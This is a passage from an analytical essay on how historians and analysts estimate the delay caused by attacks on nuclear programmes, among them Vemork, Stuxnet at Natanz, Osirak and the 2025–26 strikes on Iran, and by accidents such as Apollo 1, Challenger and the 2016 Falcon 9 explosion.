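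Walker regards the army's decision as the main reason Germany had no bomb, and the timing supports him. Germany could afford large weapons projects, since he puts its spending on rockets on the scale of the American bomb project. A German bomb programme of that size would have needed either plutonium from large reactors or enriched uranium. If it had chosen reactors, a five-month gap in heavy water could have delayed the bomb by months. Because Germany had no such programme, heavy water could have arrived almost any amount of time late without delaying a bomb.

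Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* takes the opposite view, that the months lost at Vemork may well have prevented a German victory. This would be plausible if Germany had been a few months from a bomb in 1945, but the record points to small laboratory experiments. Physics World's *A daring raid*, a book review, more reasonably calls the lost months one problem among many. But it also assumes that graphite was readily available to the Germans and would have worked as well as heavy water, which Park and colleagues' figures contradict.

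Scientific errors could still have mattered by making the army more pessimistic. Peierls argued that the German scientists never carefully estimated how much material a bomb needed and so tended to overestimate its size. Errors like that can lengthen a forecast, which may lead a government to withhold money. A better estimate probably would not have changed the outcome. The Americans, with enormous resources, had their first bomb ready in July 1945, just under three years after Speer dropped the project, so the forecast he heard was not wildly wrong, and Germany needed weapons before then.

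The attacks did not delay the world's first reactor, because Fermi's was already running almost three months before the Norwegians reached Vemork. The Allies still had reason to attack, because they could not be sure how far Germany had got. Njølstad and colleagues argue that the operations were valuable because they removed the remaining fear of a German bomb.

### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

Natural uranium contains too little uranium-235, the easily split form, for most reactors or for a bomb. The plant at Natanz, in Iran, raises the share of uranium-235, a process called enrichment, by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Iran's standard centrifuge in 2009, the IR-1, was unreliable even in normal use. Workers linked 164 IR-1s into each cascade, and 18 cascades made up a module.

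Stuxnet is malicious software that changed the speed of centrifuge motors in Iran's nuclear programme. It raised the speed in one short attack, lowered it in another about a month later, and left the machines alone in between. Centrifuges can break apart if they run too fast or shake as they pass through certain speeds. The software also switched off warnings and showed the operators old readings so that everything looked normal. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes Stuxnet as mainly the work of the United States and Israel, which wanted to slow the programme without bombing it.

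Iran never published an account of the damage, so most of the evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz to track its uranium and reported every quarter. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) collects the figures for each module. The table shows how many cascades were in each state in A26, the second module Iran installed and the one with the clearest signs of trouble.

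| Date | Enriching uranium | Under vacuum, not enriching | Out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Between November 2009 and the end of January 2010, at least 11 of Iran's centrifuge cascades, which held 1,804 machines, had serious problems. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around this time, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed. Zetter (2011), a journalist's account, describes inspectors reviewing surveillance footage from outside the cascade halls and seeing workers carry out machines at an astonishing rate. Later estimates of the number removed ranged from 1,000 to 2,000 over a few months.

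Some of these machines would have broken anyway. At a normal rate of up to 10 per cent a year, Iran would replace about 200 in three months, so a loss of 1,000 in that time is about 800 more than normal. But the normal rate may include sabotage. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), an earlier version of Stuxnet, which closed valves instead of changing speeds, was apparently active by late 2007. If it broke machines in 2008, treating that year's losses as ordinary wear would underestimate the damage from the whole operation.

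The evidence that Stuxnet caused the losses is circumstantial but fairly strong. The software's setting for normal motor speed was within about 0.1 per cent of the IR-1's, and its highest setting was close to the speed at which the rotor breaks. In November 2010, two senior Iranian officials acknowledged a cyberattack. Both played down the damage, but one said the attack had come "one year and several months ago", which fits the inspectors' figures.

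Albright and colleagues also list reasons to doubt that Stuxnet caused the losses. They could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls that Stuxnet targeted, and the plant's first module ran almost normally throughout. A batch of badly made centrifuges could have produced the same losses, although that would not explain why they ran for so long before failing. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* adds that outsiders do not know how many controllers Stuxnet infected and that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause.

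### Why the same data give different delays

Even if Stuxnet broke all of the extra 800 machines, we cannot infer how much time Iran lost from the number of broken machines. The plant's production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the machines were disappearing, and stayed at the higher rate for months.

One reason may be that Iran had installed far more machines than it was using. In November 2009 it was enriching uranium with just under 4,000 machines in 24 cascades, less than half of the machines installed. If the idle ones worked, they could replace those that were lost, and the losses may have reduced production very little. But some of them may have been idle because Stuxnet was already causing trouble, in which case they were part of the damage.

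The estimated delay from Stuxnet depends heavily on how many cascades Iran would otherwise have run. In mid-2009 about 30 were enriching uranium, 18 in the first module and 12 in A26. As a rough calculation, suppose that only 24 ran for the next year. Compared with running 30, the plant would lose 72 cascade-months of work, which 30 cascades could make up in 2.4 months. If Iran would otherwise have run all 36 cascades in the two modules, the loss would be 144 cascade-months and the delay four months. An analyst who blames faulty manufacturing for the idle cascades would attribute no delay to Stuxnet.

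This calculation assumes that every cascade is equally productive, but the rise in production suggests that the remaining cascades were working better than before. They still fell far short of the IR-1's design performance, and after February 2010 Iran had to feed in proportionally more uranium for the same output. There was no delay relative to the plant's earlier production, and Stuxnet can explain only part of the shortfall against the design standard, which Iran had never reached.

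The published estimates differ for similar reasons. A follow-up assessment in February 2011, quoted in the newspaper Dawn, concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, allowed for a little more, writing that Stuxnet produced at most "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", according to a Cato Institute commentary. Rebecca Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017) put the setback to the nuclear programme at less than three months.

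Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, is the most sceptical. She finds the evidence of damage from Stuxnet circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the attack was neither very effective nor well timed and may even have helped Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises her reasons, which are that the attack exposed weaknesses Iran might not otherwise have found and that the number of centrifuges grew after the attack was discovered in 2010.

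If she is right, Stuxnet backfired, but the later growth in Iran's centrifuge numbers is weak evidence for that. Iran had been adding centrifuges for years before the attack and would probably have added more without it. A budget increase that officials justified by citing the attack, for example, would be better evidence.

The growth of Iran's uranium stockpile does not prove that Stuxnet caused no delay, either. According to the Cato Institute commentary, Iran's low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. That is an average of about 124 kilograms a month, so a three-month delay would have reduced the final stockpile by about 370 kilograms, or 4 per cent. A loss of that size could easily go unnoticed in a total that grew almost tenfold. A delay of several years, however, would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

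Slayton also found that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. A summary on ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, puts the attackers' spending at probably hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's at probably only tens of millions. Much of the attackers' money went on intelligence, because they needed to know how the plant worked in practice as well as how to break into its computers. The attack gained a few months, which may have been worth the expense. The same summary puts the value that each side placed on Iran's programme at around $10 billion a year. If a month's delay is worth a twelfth of that, or about $830 million, one month could have covered the cost of the attack.

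### What archives and inspectors can establish

Historians can compare what scientists on the German project wrote at the time with what they said later, because an American intelligence mission recovered 394 of the project's papers after the war. Just after the war, Heisenberg vaguely attributed the mistake over graphite to impurities or poor theory, and over the following years he and his close colleagues increasingly blamed Bothe. The German army's own review cites the difficulty of making purer graphite, which Heisenberg left out.

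Soviet forces occupied the graphite manufacturer's head offices, and records of its raw materials are scarce. In 1947 one of the company's managers told Heisenberg that it could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant graphite heated to a higher temperature, which would have removed other impurities but not the boron. Even complete records would not show what the army would have done if Bothe had reported 3 millibarns, because nobody ever asked it.

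Inspectors at Natanz counted as events happened and did not depend on Iran's account of its progress, so their figures are good evidence of how much uranium Iran enriched and roughly how many cascades were running. They are much weaker evidence of why machines failed. The inspectors' job was to track nuclear material, so they had no right to ask why workers were replacing centrifuges, and the IAEA did not know exactly which motor controls the plant used. In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped all enrichment without giving a reason. It may have been repairing damage or cleaning its computers, and the inspectors' figures fit either explanation.

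Much of what outsiders know about the operation comes from journalists who interviewed American officials, and Aanonsen warns that the sources are opaque and selective. According to the journalists, managers at Natanz believed that human error had caused the damage. If people inside the plant could mistake an attack for human error, visiting inspectors' counts were unlikely to show which was responsible. Iran's maintenance logs might be more informative, since they presumably record which machines failed and when, and analysts could compare those dates with the monthly cycle of Stuxnet's attacks.

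## What comparisons of attacks and official estimates show

The evidence from Natanz shows that the effect of a single attack is hard to date, even when inspectors are counting machines. Some political scientists have compared many attacks instead. Governments also make estimates, often within days of a strike. These estimates disagreed sharply after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

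### Sixteen attacks

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They define an attack as force that a state authorises against a facility linked to a nuclear weapons programme in order to delay the bomb. Because the definition depends on intention, it includes failed raids. Counting only well-known successes would make bombing look more effective than it is.

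They asked whether each attack delayed the target state's ability to build a bomb. They drew on histories, scientists' memoirs, the nuclear trade press and official reviews of the 1991 Gulf War, so their findings on delay are judgements about each case, not measurements.

Kreps and Fuhrmann found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's nuclear programme. Wartime attacks achieved less because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann call this a paradox, since an attack on such a distant threat is also the hardest to justify under international law.

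Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes many of the wartime failures. Iranian jets hit Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980 and did only minor damage. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times, starting in 1984. In 1991 the United States bombed numerous Iraqi nuclear sites, but many bombs missed, and some sites escaped because American planners did not know they existed or where they were.

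The peacetime result rests on two strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Each destroyed a foreign-supplied reactor that had not started up and was the one main site its programme depended on. Any of these features could explain why the strikes did better than the wartime raids. The comparison includes no peacetime attack on a country close to a bomb, so it can't show whether early attacks work better because they are early or because young programmes have fewer sites.

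Some of the delay that Kreps and Fuhrmann count is indirect. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) explains that a strike can stigmatise a programme and make foreign suppliers less willing to help. France refused to assist Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1981 raid. An estimate based only on how long a new reactor takes to build would have missed this effect, because Iraq never got one. But a month before the raid, France had elected a new president, François Mitterrand, who favoured tighter controls on nuclear exports, so it might have refused some of this help anyway.

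The United States considered striking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994 but did not, and both countries later tested nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq and Syria, and neither ever built a nuclear weapon. But the programmes that escaped attack were harder targets, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened in Iraq and Syria without the bombing. American officials held back partly because they expected the consequences of attacking China or North Korea to be too severe, while Israel was able to cripple the Iraqi and Syrian programmes by destroying one building in each country.

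In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes that there have arguably been only three discriminate attacks, those on Vemork, Osirak and the Syrian reactor. She suggests that an attack's effect may depend on how advanced the program is. A country that has barely begun may find the cost of starting again unacceptable and may struggle to find a new supplier. A country that already makes its own nuclear material can rebuild faster and has more invested in carrying on, so an attack might even lead it to build a bomb sooner. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and three cases are too few to test it.

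The delay caused by an early attack is also hard to measure, because the further a country is from a bomb, the harder it is to estimate when, or whether, it would have built one.

### What the Osirak reactor could have made

Osirak, also spelled Osiraq, was a 70-megawatt research reactor that France agreed in 1975 to sell to Iraq. Israeli agents bombed its cores in France in 1979, damaging but not destroying them. The project may therefore already have been running late when eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981.

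Estimates of how long Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osiraq reactor delayed Iraq's nuclear program go as high as 15 years. That figure comes from Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, whom the political scientist Dan Reiter cites in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Israel claimed a delay of at least a decade, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Richard Betts, an American security scholar quoted in the New Statesman, saw no evidence of any delay and thought the attack might have sped the program up.

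Much of this disagreement is about whether the reactor could have served a weapons programme. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Iraq had asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France sold it a model that makes plutonium inefficiently.

Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued. The right-hand column shows how long the reactor would have taken to produce five kilograms at each estimated rate. These times are low estimates, because five kilograms is enough for only the most sophisticated type of bomb, which Iraq may not have been able to build.

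| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The US Congressional Research Service was more doubtful than any of these. Shortly after the raid, it thought the reactor would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if Iraq had evaded every inspection.

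Reiter argues that Iraq could not have evaded monitoring of the reactor. French technicians worked there continuously and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were to visit as often as every two weeks. To make one bomb's worth of plutonium, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. The reactor would also have used more fuel than research required, and France supplied the fuel.

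Critics of the inspections, among them a former IAEA official, replied that Iraq could keep inspectors out, as it did for a few months after the Iranian raid of 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His argument is weaker for the end of the 1980s, because Iraq had agreed to admit the technicians only until 1989. After that, Iraq would still have depended on France for fuel, unless it had stockpiled some.

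The fuel was another possible source of a bomb. France sent Iraq about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1980. Reiter quotes a later estimate that three bombs would take 55 kilograms, which implies that the French shipment was about two-thirds of what one bomb needed. France had developed a low-enriched fuel that could not be used in a weapon, and after the raid it declared that it would supply only this fuel to a rebuilt reactor. Reiter thinks France might have insisted on this fuel even without the raid.

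### What Iraq did after the raid

The claim that Stuxnet backfired rests mainly on Iran's growing number of centrifuges. The evidence is better for the Osirak raid, because Saddam Hussein cited it when he ordered more nuclear work. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist whom the regime had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, and Iraq hid it from inspectors.

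Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, goes further and concludes from Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme. In her account, Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget dedicated to a bomb before June 1981. She also believes that Iraq wanted Osirak to train its scientists to run a larger, uninspected reactor if Iraq ever acquired one.

Reiter, by contrast, reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. The story comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist. Some years before the memoir came out, Saddam's son-in-law had called Hamza a "professional liar". If Hamza is right, the raid accelerated an existing project. Otherwise, it may have created one.

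Tamsett replies that the later programme was bigger but started from a weaker position. Without a reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, and it could not overcome the supply, scientific and engineering problems this involved. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower, but she blames much of the failure on the regime. Scientists were afraid to admit that a method was not working, and Iraq spent years on an outdated one.

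Tamsett also argues that the money Iraq spent on enrichment might otherwise have gone into secret reactors. Iraq started designing one in 1985 and had mostly given up by 1988. Reiter doubts that the project would have gone faster without the raid. The design never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq planned to build the reactor partly from pumps and heat exchangers salvaged from Osirak.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected the 1,000 to be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would also have enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The Gulf War and the UN inspections that followed ended the programme before then. An estimate of the delay therefore has to compare two hypothetical dates for Iraq's first bomb, one with the raid and one without it.

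Jafar's forecast still gives a rough check on the published figures. If the raid had delayed Iraq by 15 years, Iraq would otherwise have had the material for a bomb by 1979, two years before the raid and before the reactor was in Iraq. Barak's figure makes sense only if it includes the years after 1991, when war and inspections held Iraq back.

A delay of ten years implies that Iraq would otherwise have had the material in 1984. That is possible if the reactor had started in about 1982 and produced two kilograms of plutonium a year without anyone noticing. But Iraq would also have needed a working bomb design, and by 1991 its scientists had not solved several problems, including how to shape the explosives that compress the core. Unless they had worked on the design much faster once they had plutonium, the plutonium would have sat in storage for years. In that case, a ten-year delay to the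 material would have delayed the bomb by two or three years at most.

It seems most likely that inspectors would have stopped Iraq from using the Osirak reactor for a bomb, given how much Iraq would have had to hide and how dependent it was on French fuel. In that case, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by very little. It may even have made the bomb come sooner by bringing the secret programme forward, because Iraq would have had less reason to start one while it still hoped to use Osirak.

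Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, defends the raid by arguing that it delayed Iraq just long enough for the Gulf War to end the programme. A short delay can be decisive, but nobody in 1981 could have planned on Iraq invading Kuwait. Reiter also thinks Iraq probably would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid.

### Months or years in Iran

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted that an attack on Iran would probably not work. Iran had spread its programme over many sites and might have hidden others. It also depended less on foreign suppliers than Iraq or Syria had, and it had enough skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly.

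Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in on 22 June, hitting nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The next day the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued an early assessment. Two people familiar with it told Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) that it put the setback to Iran's nuclear program at only a few months, and the Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests* reports a figure of less than six months.

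The DIA based its estimate on a preliminary damage assessment by the military command that oversees American forces in the region. According to The Irish Times' *US intelligence report says strikes on Iran did not destroy two nuclear sites* (2025), the agency concluded that Iran could restart key components, including centrifuges, within months. It also found that Iran had moved much of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes. The agency had "low confidence" in its estimate.

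Two days after the DIA's report, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, gave a much longer estimate. He said that the strikes had destroyed several key facilities that Iran would have to rebuild "over the course of years", Defense One (2025) reported. He cited new intelligence from a source or method that had been accurate in the past, which outsiders cannot check. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also said the setback would last years, according to Just Security, while the top US general left the assessment to the intelligence agencies. Israeli officials believed the strikes had set Iran back several years.

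Some of this disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Rebuilding a wrecked plant, producing enough uranium for a bomb and making a working weapon all take different lengths of time. Ratcliffe was referring to rebuilding the facilities, while the DIA was referring mainly to restarting work. A buried plant might take years to replace, but centrifuges that survived elsewhere could be enriching uranium within months.

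A more useful estimate became public in May 2026, when Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported how US intelligence agencies had changed their view of the whole path to a bomb. The table lists it with the earlier statements.

| Estimate | Date made | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA | June 2025 | Setback to the programme | A few months |
| CIA director | June 2025 | Rebuilding several facilities | Years |
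| Israeli officials | June 2025 | Setback to the programme | Several years |
| US agencies, before the strikes | By June 2025 | Producing the uranium and building a bomb | 3–6 months |
| US agencies, after the strikes | Summer 2025 | Producing the uranium and building a bomb | 9–12 months |

The strikes therefore added about six months if we take the middle of each range, but could have added as little as three or as much as nine if the true values lie at opposite ends. News reports that the attack had pushed the timeline back to "up to a year" were giving the total time, but are easy to misread as giving the delay.

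The agencies' figures estimate how long Iran would take to build a bomb if it decided to, so they are also not forecasts of when it will have one. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and US intelligence agencies and the IAEA say that it stopped working on a warhead in 2003. If Iran did not intend to build a bomb, then strictly speaking the strikes did not delay one, but they gave other governments about six more months to react if Iran changed its mind.

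### The uranium that survived

Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it to the roughly 90 per cent a bomb needs. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, when there is the most material to process. By the standard formula, and with typical assumptions about waste, going from 60 to 90 per cent takes only about 1 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent from natural uranium, so a small plant could do it.

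This is probably why destroying three large plants added months to the estimate, not years. The plants mattered far more for making additional uranium than for finishing what Iran already had. Brown and colleagues' interdiction model, which treats an attack as adding time to an unfinished task, leads to the same conclusion. An attacker can't delay a task that the other side has nearly completed, though it can destroy or seize the product.

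Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the two sides agreed a truce on 7 April. Nuclear sites were a smaller part of this campaign. American strikes concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms industry, although Israel hit several nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing facility in late March. Slattery and colleagues reported that the American estimate was still nine months to a year as of early May.

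Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, was not surprised. As far as he knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. US officials considered sending troops to seize the material.

The estimate may be unchanged because Iran had made no progress since the previous summer, because the new strikes undid some progress it had made, or because analysts had learned too little to revise the figure. If Iran had made no progress, the 2025 strikes would have delayed it by more calendar time than the estimate suggests, because ten months later it had not begun to recover. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

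An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) argued, more optimistically, that the first campaign had largely neutralised the programme before the second began. That fits Iran's loss of large-scale uranium enrichment capacity but is harder to reconcile with the stockpile.

The intelligence figures may also understate how long a weapon would take, because Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, the former inspector whose institute also studied Stuxnet, told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. The killings would affect work on the weapon itself, which bombing an enrichment plant does not slow.

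Inspectors could settle some of these questions, but Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since June 2025. They visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, the same month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. In a confidential report that November, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not resume while the US president was threatening further attacks.

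The status of Iran's fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, is especially uncertain. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. If the plant is intact and has centrifuges, Iran may not need to rebuild anything to finish enriching its stockpile. If it was still an empty hall, or the bombs destroyed it, the surviving uranium is much less useful. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

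Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2012 prediction has held up fairly well so far, though not entirely for the reasons they gave. The delay was limited because Iran had uranium it could move and tunnels that bombs could not reach. The spread of sites did not protect the three known plants. It is still unclear whether their worry about hidden plants was justified, or whether, as Braut-Hegghammer suggested, an attack on a country as advanced as Iran might hasten a bomb.

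### Who makes the estimates

Most of the people who estimate these delays have a stake in the answer. A government that has just bombed a country wants to show that the bombing achieved something. President Trump said the strikes "completely and fully obliterated" Iran's facilities before the intelligence agencies had finished their first assessments. Barak gave his 15-year figure in 2002, when the United States was debating another war with Iraq.

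A government that says an attack caused a long delay may later need to argue the opposite. In March 2026 the US vice-president said the aim of the new war was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, eight months after strikes that officials said had set Iran's nuclear programme back by years. Both claims can be true if the aim was to prevent rebuilding, but a second attack is harder to justify if the first caused a long delay.

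The country under attack has its own reasons to mislead. Iraq used the raid on Osirak to pretend its nuclear projects were over, which helped it hide the new programme. A government that wants to look strong may play down the damage, as Iranian officials did after Stuxnet. Former scientists can also be unreliable. Hamza first claimed that Iraq thought it could fool the inspectors at Osirak, but later conceded that cheating with that reactor would have been difficult.

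An estimate deserves more weight when it goes against the interests of the people who made it. The DIA is part of the department that carried out the American strikes, yet it reported a shorter setback than its political leaders were claiming. The later estimate by several agencies, about six months added to the time needed to build a bomb, is also much closer to the DIA's figure than to "years". This agreement is not conclusive, because the agencies share much of their information and the sources spoke anonymously.

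The historical cases suggest that better evidence may take a long time to arrive. Outsiders learned how large Iraq's secret programme had become only when UN inspectors went in after the 1991 war, ten years after the raid. Scholars were still revising their accounts of it two decades later.

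## What accident investigations show

From the first day, accident investigators usually have access to the wreckage, the instrument readings and the people who were there, whereas UN inspectors in Iraq had to wait years for access. Accident investigators can often explain a failure within months, but their task is to prevent another one, and they seldom estimate how much delay the accident caused. To estimate the delay, an analyst has to compare their findings with the launch or operating record.

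### From wreckage to cause

On 27 January 1967 a fire in the cabin of Apollo 1 killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. They were rehearsing a launch on the pad in Florida, about three weeks before they were due to fly. NASA set up a review board the same day.

The board began by protecting the evidence. According to NASA's *Investigation and Analyses*, security staff impounded the launch complex, and photographers recorded the spacecraft before anyone moved anything. Engineers practised on a second spacecraft before removing delicate parts from the burnt one. They hung a false floor with transparent panels inside the cabin to avoid disturbing what lay below. By 27 March the investigators had finished taking the spacecraft apart, taken about 5,000 photographs and catalogued more than 1,000 items. They also examined individual wires under magnification for the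 small pits that an electric arc leaves in metal.

Telemetry, the readings a spacecraft transmits, helped investigators estimate when the fire started. About nine seconds before the crew reported a fire, the voltage on one power circuit jumped and a tracking beacon cut out for 1.7 seconds. Engineers tested a similar beacon and found that losing power for a hundredth of a second was enough to cause that gap. A brief electric arc would fit these readings. The board thought the fire probably started at that moment, but warned that the disturbance could have been a result of the fire rather than its cause.

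The board then ruled out other explanations, including static electricity, spontaneous combustion and heat from machinery. It settled on an electrical arc near the equipment that controlled the cabin's air, possibly where a power cable passed under the edge of a small metal door. Nobody could prove this, because the fire had destroyed the cable and the edge of the door. To check the rest of the account, engineers built a full-scale model of the cabin, filled it with the same flammable materials and lit it at the suspected spot. The duration of the fire and the rise in pressure closely matched those in the accident.

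NASA could start repairs without knowing which wire had sparked, because the board had identified the conditions that turned a small spark into a disaster, including a sealed cabin full of pure oxygen, a great deal of flammable material and no quick way out. The Senate received the board's report on 9 April, ten weeks after the fire, but astronauts did not fly again for another 18 months. The length of the Apollo stand-down depended almost entirely on how much NASA had to redesign, whereas for the REXUS rockets it depended partly on how quickly investigators found the cause.

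Investigators now often organise this kind of elimination as a fault tree. They write the failure at the top of a diagram, list everything that could have directly caused it, and then list what could have caused each of those things. A test or a piece of debris may rule out a whole branch. Separate teams can work on different branches at the same time, so a wrong theory need not delay the investigation.

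### Why nobody stopped it

Investigators who look no further than the broken part or the last person to touch it may correct the wrong thing. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain* with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The US Navy first blamed the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, which better training alone would not have fixed. The study also cites research on military aircraft accidents which found that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety during concept development. Such early errors tend to be slow to correct because so much later work depends on them.

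The best-known organisational explanation concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. At the televised hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated that a rubber seal of the kind used in the shuttle's boosters would fail in the cold. In a 1996 study, the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA had kept flying with a seal that some of its own people knew was a risk. She attributed this to the "normalization of deviance", which Kroll and colleagues summarise as social, political and economic conditions that obscured people's safety concerns.

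Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttle had come home safely, so they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each successful flight made the damage seem more normal. In Vaughan's account, the managers who approved the launch were mostly following NASA's rules. That makes the problem harder to correct than misconduct would be, because replacing the managers would leave the rules and habits in place.

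Before the Apollo fire, NASA had similarly tested and flown its Mercury and Gemini capsules in pure oxygen without a disaster. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) concludes that this record made people complacent. Nobody had classed the rehearsal in which the fire broke out as hazardous, although there had been other serious oxygen fires and NASA had commissioned research on the subject. The committee could not adequately explain how hundreds of highly trained people, including the astronauts, had missed the danger.

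Part of the explanation may be that the danger is much easier to see now. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events. Those who were told how an event had ended rated that ending as more likely than those who were not told, and tended to believe they would have expected it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Someone reading the files after an accident knows which warning mattered, while the engineers who received it had also received many warnings that were not followed by accidents. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that operators generally acted in good faith on the information they had.

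Some people are still at fault even after an investigator allows for hindsight. The night before the *Challenger* accident, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters argued against launching in the cold. An investigator can look for objections like theirs, made before the event and about the part that later failed.

Hindsight can also make people overestimate the delay an accident caused. If a flaw looks obvious afterward, they may assume that a competent team would have fixed it early and easily, and so blame the accident for the whole stand-down. Suppose a project halts for twelve months after an accident, and the flaw behind it takes eight months to correct. If an inspector had found the flaw the day before the accident, the project might still have lost eight months. In that case, the accident itself added only four of the twelve months, though the flaw may account for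 all of them.

### A suspected sniper

On 1 September 2016, a Falcon 9 rocket exploded in Florida while SpaceX was preparing it for an engine test. The blast also destroyed its cargo, the Israeli communications satellite AMOS-6. The first abnormal reading came 93 milliseconds before the loss of data, according to Spaceflight101's *SpaceX narrows Cause of Falcon 9 Explosion to high-pressure Helium Breach*. Investigators reviewed about 3,000 channels of data, collected the debris and mapped every plausible cause in a fault tree. They soon suspected a large breach in the helium system inside the upper stage's oxygen tank.

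Sabotage remained possible, because a bullet could have made the breach. Gizmodo's *Musk Believed a Sniper Took Out a Falcon 9 Rocket in 2016*, drawing on Eric Berger's reporting, describes how SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had employees investigate whether someone had shot at the rocket. He suspected United Launch Alliance (ULA), a competitor that leased a building about a mile from the pad. Fortune (2016), citing unnamed industry sources, reported that SpaceX officials had seen an odd shadow and a white object on the building's roof. SpaceX engineers fired at helium tanks to see how they would burst. The company sent its video, audio and analysis to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, and took its theory to the FBI.

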